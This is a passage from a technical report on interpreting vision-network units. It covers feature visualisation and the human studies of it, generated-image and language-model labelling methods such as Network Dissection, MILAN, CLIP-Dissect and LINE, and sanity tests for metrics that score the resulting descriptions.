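$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

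where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images, for instance on large differences between neighbouring pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

The method can separate what raises the activation from what accompanies it in photographs. For the curve detectors of InceptionV1, it produced curves, while many of the top photographs for one detector showed clocks. The result also depends on the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too small, the image fills with fine noise that strongly activates the unit but that people can't interpret. If $\lambda$ is too large, the image mostly reflects $R$. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes everything look smooth.

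An optimum can also be very unlike a typical example. A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number independently follows a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image is uniform grey, but almost every image drawn at random looks like static. Zhou and colleagues argue that activation maximisation has the same problem, because it returns one extreme point from a distribution whose typical members may look different.

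In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes optimised images the way it processes natural ones. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In each layer, they measured the correlation between the two sets of activations and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 that between photographs of different classes.

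The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, photographs of cats were about as similar to an optimised cat as to photographs of pizza. Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, since an optimised image can have odd colours or textures and still show the right object. A mismatch is more serious if it lasts into the layers that detect parts of objects. The result applies to one visualisation method on the output units of one network, but Geirhos and colleagues offer the test as a routine check for others. They also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on natural images hardly changes.

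They also make a more general theoretical argument. Suppose you know the images on which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and both values. For any neural network that fits these facts, there is another that fits them equally well but behaves very differently on other images. The best prediction with a guarantee for any new image is therefore the midpoint between the two values. This is a worst case over all possible networks, so it doesn't show that trained networks are this unpredictable. Researchers have directly tested whether optimised images help people predict how real units behave.

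### What people learn from the images

Borowski and colleagues ran the first such study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants looked at reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. People who saw natural images, which were meant as a simple baseline, were right 92% of the time, clearly more often than those who saw optimised images. They were also faster and more confident.

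*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine models and 767 units, with more than 130,000 responses. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. With natural images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimised images were less helpful, even for a model trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, although this training was supposed to make the images clearer. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

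Those scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models with less extreme images. When the new images came from the 99th percentile (roughly the 500th strongest of 50,000), scores based on natural images dropped sharply and scores based on optimised images fell close to chance. Scores dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they tested only natural images.

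The red unit example has the same problem. Its 500th image shows an ordinary red object, so a participant who had learned "fire engine" would have little basis for an answer. The harder task would be unfair if strong and moderate activations formed separate peaks, because each peak could reflect a different behaviour. The researchers checked and found a single peak with a smooth tail.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024 they automated the task by replacing human judgements with a measure of how similar two images look. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that this measure correlates with the human results, and that most of the differences it shows between models come from a minority of units that are very hard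 to interpret.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, from which participants could learn little or nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they reached 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They probably used elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, a person can reject the new image that shows corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

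In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% against 80%. After subtracting the baselines, Colin and colleagues found the opposite order, with ViT-B/32 ahead by 27 points to 23. But the reversal depends on correcting by subtraction. As a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, both models' gains are about 57%. The control does show that a raw difference of three points is weak evidence of which model is easier to interpret.

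In the replacement task, participants see an optimised image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responds, then click where they expect it to respond in a new photograph, so there is no wrong answer to eliminate. On a scale where 50 is chance, SAE features from an ordinary classifier, ViT-B, scored 86. Features from CLIP scored 79.7 and features from DINOv2 scored 71. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, although independent descriptions of its features agreed least. People can evidently be confident that a set of images shows a particular concept while disagreeing about what that concept is.

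### Images generated from a prompt

A text-to-image model can supply realistic pictures without a dataset to search. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, used one in place of the penalty $R$. Their method optimises the prompt and leaves the pixels to the generator:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[a(G(t, z))\big]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $t$ is the prompt, $z$ is the random noise from which the generator builds an image, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over that noise. The software draws new noise at every step, so the prompt has to work for many images, and a researcher can then use it to generate as many as needed. A researcher can also fix part of the prompt, for example to "the shape of", to study one aspect of what a unit responds to.

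The images can reveal that a classifier relies on something unexpected. When Pennisi and colleagues maximised the output for "padlock", they got patterns of wood with no padlock. But the optimised part of the prompt is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any word, so a person can't read that part.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the prompt readable. A language model, BERT, fills in the blanks of a sentence, and the generator, Stable Diffusion, draws the result. The software measures the unit's activation and adjusts a set of numbers that steer BERT's choice of words. The activation alone was too weak a signal to work well, so the software also tracks the words with the best average results so far and trains BERT's choices towards them.

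They compared prompts on 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many of 100 generated images activated the target class:

| Prompt | Classes tied to incidental features | Classes tied to the object itself |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43 | 86 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

For classes that the model recognises by the object itself, optimisation gained almost nothing over using the class name. The gain came from classes where the model relies on incidental features, such as the background, which are the cases where an investigator most needs help. But there were only 15 classes in each group, and results varied widely within each group, so even the 20-point gap is uncertain.

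Time is another constraint. Carnemolla and colleagues report about ten minutes of optimisation per class. At that rate, one machine would take 38 days to process InceptionV1's 5,500 channels and most of a year to process a single dictionary of 49,152 SAE features.

Output classes are also an easy target, because they have names. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts are a bottleneck for internal units, since optimisation can reach only the images that some prompt would produce. Their alternative guides the generator directly with the unit's activation. It aims to draw images from

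$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how probable an image is among natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\beta = 1$, an increase of 2 in activation makes an image about seven times as likely as before, relative to the others. The images stay close to natural ones while shifting towards what the unit responds to.

In a small blind study of 100 features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and a recent form of activation maximisation 1.92. The raters did not score top-activating photographs, which had beaten optimised images in the earlier human studies, so it is still unclear whether generated images are more informative than those found by a plain dataset search.

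### When the generator is wrong

An image generator's errors can lead to false conclusions about a unit. Suppose a unit responds to snow but not to sleds. If the generator puts snow in nine out of ten pictures of "a dog sled", the average activation will be high and the pipeline will record that the unit responds to sleds. Requesting a sled on sand would expose the mistake, if the generator can draw one without adding snow.

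A unit can also seem not to respond to a concept because the image generator failed to draw it, so the network never saw a picture of it. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) found this problem with abstract phrases such as "weighted axis" in *LINE*, which uses generated images to search for descriptions. They expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images, where good generators may not exist.

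Editing a photograph gives a more controlled comparison because most of the scene stays the same. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the matching neurons fell almost to zero. In other cases, the edit left the object in place or added visible artefacts. A failed edit can make a correct description look wrong because the neuron still responds to the object. Artefacts can also suppress the activation, which would appear to support the description even if it were wrong.

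These errors are harder to notice when the same generator produces both the evidence and the test images. Zaigrajew and colleagues normally used SDXL, which also produces the images for one of their benchmarks. When they switched to another generator, FLUX, their scores on that benchmark fell, but the two versions did equally well on an evaluation without generated images. Part of the original score therefore came from using the same generator for both evidence and testing.

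The checks in *DEXTER* have a similar limitation. Carnemolla and colleagues started some searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and the method still found features relevant to the class. They also added the main cue from each written report to the image prompt, and the activation rose. This is decent evidence that the starting words do not determine the result and that the reports describe cues the classifier uses. But both checks use images from Stable Diffusion. If it adds snow to every sled, a report that names "sled" as the cue would pass even if the classifier responds to the snow instead. Photographs of sleds on bare ground would reveal the error.

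## Turning images into a written description

Once a pipeline has a unit's images and activations, it needs a phrase that describes what the unit responds to. Early methods chose the phrase from a fixed list of concepts. Later methods use language models to write it, so they can describe concepts that aren't on a list, but they also need a way to check that a plausible phrase is accurate.

### Matching units to labelled images

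Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) presented the first automatic method in *Network Dissection*. It compares where a unit activates with where people have marked a concept. The inputs are a network and Broden, a dataset with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel.

1. Software records the unit's activation at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
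2. It enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the labels and marks the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU), where $M$ is the marked area in an image, $L$ is the labelled area and the sums run over images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

4. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the description, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

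Suppose the marked area covers 300 pixels and the "dog" labels cover 400, with 200 pixels in both. The union is 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 0.4. The cutoff is much lower, since 20 shared pixels in a union of 500 would reach it.

The fixed 0.5% threshold can make the method miss units that detect common concepts. Broden assigns every pixel one of eleven colours. If grey covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that responds only to grey can reach an IoU of at most about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, so the method won't count it as a grey detector.

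Bau and colleagues also used their method to test whether channels are a sensible choice of unit. They replaced the 256 channels in one layer of a scene classifier with random mixtures that carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so channels in that layer match nameable concepts much more often than random mixtures of them do.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that needs labels for whole images but no pixel masks. INVERT scores a concept by its AUC, the chance that a random image showing the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For example, if two images with water have activations of 5 and 2, and three without water have 3, 1 and 0, the image with water has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is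 0.83.

INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It keeps the best few single concepts, extends each with another concept, keeps the best few results and continues up to a set length. An earlier extension of Network Dissection did the same, using IoU as the score. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) gives "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" as an example. Allowing longer formulas raises the score almost automatically, because an exhaustive search can always return a shorter one. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the longer formula describes the unit better.

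### Learning from human descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model to describe units as people would. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions highlighted. For training data, they showed annotators sets of images like these and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. They collected 60,000 descriptions, three for each of about 20,000 units from seven models.

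MILAN uses two models trained on these descriptions. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the image set $E$ with the phrase $d$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability of that phrase for any unit at all. From 50 candidate captions, the software returns the one that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the pointwise mutual information between the phrase and the images. Suppose people would call a set of images "animals" with probability 0.10 and "dog snouts" with probability 0.05, but across all units they use "animals" 5% of the time and "dog snouts" 0.1%. An ordinary captioning model would return "animals". Dividing each probability by the phrase's overall frequency gives 2 for "animals" and 50 for "dog snouts".

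Such a strong penalty on common phrases also discourages words like "the" and makes the output clumsy. Hernandez and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which means dividing by the fifth root of the frequency. "Dog snouts" still scores higher, but only slightly (0.20 to 0.18).

The best evidence for MILAN is an experiment in which Hernandez and colleagues used its descriptions to improve a flawed classifier. They trained the classifier on photographs from ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half of the photographs. It was 58.8% accurate on test photographs labeled with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these raised the accuracy by 4.9 points, or by 3.1 points if the team did not use the misleading test images to decide how many to delete. When they chose units without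 using the descriptions, the gain was less than one point. The descriptions were accurate enough to locate part of the problem, but deleting units did not restore most of the lost accuracy.

### Comparing activations with text

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human labels. The method takes the network, any set of unlabelled images and a list of concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the software then looks for the word that best fits the images that activate a given unit.

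Simple measures of similarity worked poorly, probably because they give too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. The version that worked best scores a word $t$ by

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + w_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word for image $x$, with the probabilities of all the words summing to 1. The weight $w_x$ falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. If CLIP assigns a word zero probability for the top image, that image multiplies the word's score (before the logarithm) by 0.002. The factor for the hundredth image is 0.03, so a bad match there lowers the score less. The last term penalises words that fit most units in the layer.

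CLIP-Dissect described all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. It can also identify concepts that none of the images show. Using CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons in the output layer and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. A person would be unlikely to guess "heron" from the images for two heron neurons, which included dolphins and dinosaurs.

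The method has two main weaknesses: it ignores where in an image the unit activates, and it usually returns a single word.

### Caption, summarise, generate, select

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method built from existing models without training a new one.

1. Software adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, then selects the images and crops that activate the unit most.
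2. An image-captioning model, BLIP, writes a caption for each of them.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them share.
4. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each description.
5. The network processes all 50 images, and the software ranks them by the unit's activation.

The software orders descriptions by the average squared rank of their five best images, with lower averages placing better. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 give an average of 20.6, while ranks of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 give 56.4. The software then multiplies each description's placing by how similar its generated images are to the unit's original images, and returns the description with the best product.

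Step 5 improves on summarising captions alone because it tests each candidate on the unit itself. But it only compares the five candidates with each other, so it still selects one when all five are wrong.

### A search guided by the unit's activation

LINE, from Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses the activations to look for better candidates.

1. Software runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and averages the unit's activation for each class. The five best class names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard, with new scores based on generated images.
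2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard, writes a few sentences of reasoning and proposes a concept of one to three words. The prompt contains worked examples. In one of them, "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" score highly, and the answer is "polka dots".
3. The image generator SDXL makes five pictures of the concept from varied angles and in varied lighting.
4. The concept's score is the unit's mean activation on those five pictures, and it goes onto the scoreboard.
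5. Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds.
6. In a final summary step, the language model reads the three best concepts and proposes one that covers them. The software scores it in the same way.
7. LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

Mean activation has an advantage over AUC for guiding the search. Once the generated images activate a unit more than almost any reference image does, AUC is close to 1 and can no longer distinguish a good concept from a better one.

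Zaigrajew and colleagues published the full record for one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. These are some of the entries:

| Round | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

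LINE produced "weightlifting" in the third round, and the remaining seven produced nothing better. Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts already on the scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider "table-based exercise" an effective summary of what the neuron has learned. This seems generous, since the phrase scored less than half as much as "weightlifting" and Llama's justification for it rested on the claim that weightlifting involves a table.

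Llama generated the winning description for 25% of neurons on average, and for up to 44% in some networks. For the other neurons, the winning description was an ImageNet class name. When the team cut the starting vocabulary to a tenth of its size, the share of new concepts rose to as much as 58%, so the search can partly compensate for a poor starting vocabulary. In a test with 20 rounds, the search kept finding better concepts until about round 15.

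The 25% figure shows that ImageNet's class names often don't score highest, which isn't surprising for a list of 1,000 kinds of object. It is weaker evidence that the new descriptions are more accurate, because LINE picks the highest of up to 21 averages, each based on only five pictures, and some probably win by chance. When Zaigrajew and colleagues checked with natural photographs, the best concept from the starting scoreboard did about as well as LINE's final answer.

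Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared LINE's pictures with optimised ones from DEXTER and DiffExplainer, using features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. On average, LINE's pictures activated the features more strongly than DEXTER's but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. They attribute DiffExplainer's advantage to visual noise that raises the activation without showing anything recognisable. LINE's pictures were easier to interpret. LINE also needs only the activations, while the other two methods need gradients as well (how small changes to the input would affect the activation).

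Generating images accounts for 88% of LINE's running time. LINE takes a reported 410 seconds per neuron for one ResNet-50. At that rate, it would need more than 18 days to describe the 3,904 neurons that CLIP-Dissect described in four minutes.

### When the right word is missing

A method that takes its labels from a fixed list can't describe concepts missing from that list. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that responds to splashes of water, and neither Network Dissection nor its logical extension had a clear equivalent for "splashes". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden. A low score is therefore not evidence that a unit has no clear meaning.

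Language models can also miss concepts. MILAN described one neuron as "noodle dishes" although the images included brass instruments, a mistake that Hernandez and colleagues attribute to concepts missing from its training data. LINE can use any word in Llama's vocabulary, but it bases its proposals on the concepts already on its scoreboard. It labeled one feature linked to the class "bathing cap" as "graduation attire", with a fairly low activation, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting classes unrelated to the feature.

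Network Dissection leaves a unit unlabeled when no concept reaches an IoU of 0.04. MILAN and LINE have no such cutoff, so they always return a phrase.

### Too narrow or too broad

A description can be true of every top-activating image and still be too broad to be useful. MILAN described one neuron as "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". Describe-and-Dissect produced "various perched creatures" for another. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to that method's cropping step, which can produce fragments that a captioning model can't identify.

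LINE tends to make the opposite mistake, because it selects the concept with the highest mean activation. The unit from the previous section responds to red things, with average activations of 8 for fire engines and 4 for everything else red. Pictures of "a fire engine" would score about 8, while pictures of "a red object", with the same share of fire engines as the dataset, would score 4.2. LINE would return "fire engine", although fire engines are only 50 of the 1,000 images that activate the unit. Measuring overlap would expose the mistake, since the IoU between the fire engine images and all 1,000 is only 0.05.

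The summary step can't reliably correct this, because the average for a broad category can't exceed that of its best subcategory, as long as the generator draws both faithfully. For one neuron in DINOv3, "hare" scored 1.25, "wood rabbit" 1.05 and the summary "mammal" 0.69, so LINE returned "hare". INVERT returned "leporid", which covers both hares and rabbits and looks like the best of the four descriptions.

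Removing an object from a photograph can't show how broad a description should be. When Zaigrajew and colleagues edited out the steam train, they also removed a train, a vehicle and a large dark object, so the drop in activation supports all four descriptions equally. A better test would replace the steam train with an electric one.

### Features without names

Many units in early layers respond to textures, edges or combinations of colours, which are harder to put into words than objects. Bau and colleagues asked people whether Network Dissection's description of each unit fitted the patches that most activated it in 15 images. They included only units that people had been able to interpret, which left 57 of the 96 units in the first layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth.

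| Layer | Accepted descriptions by Network Dissection | Accepted descriptions by people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 37% | 82% |
| Fifth | 71% | 91% |

The gap between the columns is largest in the first layer, so a limited vocabulary explains much of the problem there. People could name many of these features, but Broden had no labels for them. A similar problem appears in the fourth layer, where a person described one unit as "horizontal lines", while the software chose "crosswalk", an object that has such lines. But the first layer also had 39 units that people could not interpret consistently, and a larger vocabulary may not help with those.

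A description must also be precise enough to distinguish similar neurons. The phrase "curved line" fits all ten curve neurons that Cammarata and colleagues studied, and telling them apart requires an orientation and a radius. A program could write "a curve with a radius of 60 pixels, tilted by 45 degrees", but checking that phrase with LINE's method would require an image generator to draw exactly that curve.

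When a method can only suggest objects, its descriptions may be odd but still informative. LINE described one feature linked to the class "daisy" as "sulphur-crested cockatoo", while DEXTER described it as "flower". The cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, and many daisies are white with a yellow centre. The feature may respond to yellow next to white, a pattern missing from both descriptions. This is only a guess, but a pipeline could test it with pictures of fried eggs, which are also white and yellow.

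Hernandez and colleagues deleted units from a classifier in an order based on MILAN's descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when they started with units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they started with units whose descriptions had many nouns or deleted units at random. Part of the effect may come from position, because units described with adjectives are most common in the early layers, which all later layers depend on. Still, a pipeline that can only name objects may miss units that the network relies on heavily.

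### What one phrase leaves out

A single phrase is especially misleading for a polysemantic unit. For example, MILAN's description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE's search has a similar bias, because the language model keeps developing the highest-scoring concept. In the weightlifting example, "pool table" was the best concept at the start, but the final description doesn't account for it. The neuron may respond to pool tables separately, or to something that gyms and games rooms have in common. The scoreboard contains the evidence for both possibilities, so it is worth publishing with the description.

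A formula with OR can list several meanings. For neuron 4e:55, it could be "cat faces OR car fronts OR cat legs". But it doesn't say how strongly the neuron responds to each of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, propose a weighted sum of concepts instead, which can be written as

$$a(x) \approx \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x)$$

where $c_j(x)$ states how far concept $j$ is present in image $x$ and $w_j$ is its weight. For the red unit, 4 × "red" + 4 × "fire engine" predicts an activation of 8 for fire engines and 4 for red sofas, which is correct for both.

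But weighted sums can't express every pattern. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. A sum with positive weights for "grass" and "animal" would wrongly predict some activation for an empty meadow. An AND formula would handle this case, but it has no weights. Both kinds of description also become hard to read as they grow. A sum of 20 weighted concepts may predict activations well without helping a person much to understand what the unit does.

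The strongest reason to describe a unit with more than one phrase is that its weaker activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. As with the red unit, a phrase that fits all the top images can miss most of what the unit contributes to the network's output.

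## Scoring a description against the unit

A description implies that the unit should activate on images that fit the phrase and not on others. Software can test this on a set of images and return a score, and researchers usually rank description methods by these scores. But papers use different scoring formulas, and some popular ones give nearly the same score when a description misses half of what the unit responds to.

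### Two lists and a metric

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted the evaluation methods of 19 studies into one framework, which they call NeuronEval. Every method in it has three ingredients:

- The activation vector $a$ lists the unit's activation on each image in a probing dataset.
- The concept vector $c$ lists how well the description fits each image, from 0 to 1.
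- The metric compares the two vectors and returns a score.

The concept vector can come from human labels, a model such as CLIP, or an image generator. With a generator, an image counts as showing a concept if its prompt named that concept. Network Dissection makes a similar comparison but counts pixels instead of images. The images used for scoring should differ from those used to produce the description. Otherwise, a description can score well by fitting the quirks of a few images.

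Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates only on pets, so $a$ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The description "dog" gives $c$ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" gives six ones. The main metrics are:

- Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description.
- Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit.
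- IoU is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.
- Correlation measures how closely the two vectors rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

- AUC, as in INVERT, is the chance that an image fitting the description gets a higher activation than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half.
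- Mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on images that fit the description minus the average on the rest.

Some papers use these names differently. Klotz and colleagues treated the unit as a classifier for the concept when they compared SAE features with human labels, so their precision is this report's recall, and vice versa. NeuronEval uses "inverse AUC" for what this report calls AUC, and "AUC" for a version with the two vectors swapped.

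| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The last three metrics have no value for "animal" because all six images fit it, which leaves nothing to compare them with.

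"Animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" get perfect precision too. The problem with recall matters more in practice, because the most common human test measures recall. People look at the top-activating images and say whether the phrase fits them. Bau and colleagues collected ratings for Network Dissection in a similar way, so a high acceptance rate there doesn't rule out descriptions that are far too broad.

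### Rare concepts

AUC and MAD both pick out "pet" in the small example. They do much worse when most images are unrelated to the unit, which is usually the case.

Suppose a unit activates on 100 of 1,000 images, always with an activation of 1, and all 100 show pets. A narrow description fits only 50 of these images, so the unit also activates on 50 of the 950 images that don't fit. AUC is (900 + 0.5×50)/950, or about 0.97, and MAD is 1 − 50/950, or about 0.95, but IoU is only 0.5.

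The table also includes a broad description, which fits all 100 pets and 100 other images. The last column shows the same narrow description with a dataset of 100,000 images, still with only 100 pets.

| Metric | Exact | Narrow | Broad | Narrow, rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
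| AUC | 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |

AUC and MAD clearly penalise the broad description but barely penalise the narrow one. The pets that the narrow description misses are grouped with the images that don't fit it, where images without any pet far outnumber them. The penalty shrinks as the concept gets rarer. This especially affects SAE features, because training pushes them to activate rarely.

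The same problem arises with polysemantic units. For neuron 4e:55, a metric that can't detect which images a description misses will score "cat faces" almost as highly as a complete list of the neuron's meanings.

### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests that any metric should pass. Each test damages the concept vector that best fits a unit.

The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the vector to 0 with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the concept covers about twice as many images, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this share was above 90% in every test.

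They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, six with vision models and two with language models. They also used simulated units that match a concept exactly, with activation rates ranging from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives the average shares for the real units.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
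| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | Fail |

Only the first five of the 18 metrics passed. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the averages, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests because they depend mostly on the many images that neither fit the description nor activate the unit. The criterion that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose descriptions passed with some settings and failed with others.

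Precision's 46% is close to the share of about 50% expected of a metric that can't detect the damage. Removing labels at random doesn't change precision on average, but on real units it moves up or down by chance, so it falls for roughly half of them.

AUC's average of 53% combines very different results. On the bird photographs of CUB, where every concept in the test appeared in at least 5% of images, AUC fell for all units. For the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose classes each make up 0.1% of the images, it fell for only 21% of units. AUC is therefore useful in some settings, but it is unsafe when nobody knows in advance how rare a unit's concept is.

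AUC's share on those ImageNet units depends on the threshold, rising from 21% to 78% when the threshold is lowered from 0.001 to 0.0001. But for an exact match, the drop in AUC shrinks toward zero as the concept gets rarer, so any fixed threshold fails once the concept is rare enough. The drop in IoU is 0.5 however rare the concept is. Differences in the fourth decimal place are also of little use when a score comes from a few dozen generated images.

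Another objection is that real descriptions don't miss images at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the random subsets with real subcategories, such as one kind of dog in place of all dogs. AUC fell for 54% of units with subcategories and 52% with random subsets, while IoU fell for 92% and 97%, so random subsets seem to be a fair substitute for real subcategories.

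### Units with a known answer

A metric could detect damaged labels and still give the wrong description the highest score. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, mostly on output units, whose correct descriptions are known from the classes they represent. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.

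Results for one ImageNet vision transformer show how much scores depend on which wrong answers are available. The first column uses only the 1,000 classes and their units. The second adds broader categories, such as dogs, with a matching unit for each.

| Metric | Classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 |
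| AUC | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Almost any metric works when the alternatives are unrelated classes, even recall. But recall and MAD are nearly worthless for choosing between "dog" and "beagle". An evaluation that compares the right description only with random wrong ones would miss this difference between metrics.

Across all ten settings, correlation had the highest average score (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Precision failed a sanity test but still averaged 0.80, so a metric that fails a test can still be useful for ranking. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that hidden units, which are the ones pipelines mostly describe, may differ systematically from output units.

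Cosine similarity passes both sanity tests, but correlation is safer because cosine similarity depends on a unit's average activation. That average has no functional importance, since the next layer can cancel it with a constant. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute units, cosine similarity dropped from the top of the ranking to almost zero, while the other metrics didn't change.

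### Why weaker metrics are popular

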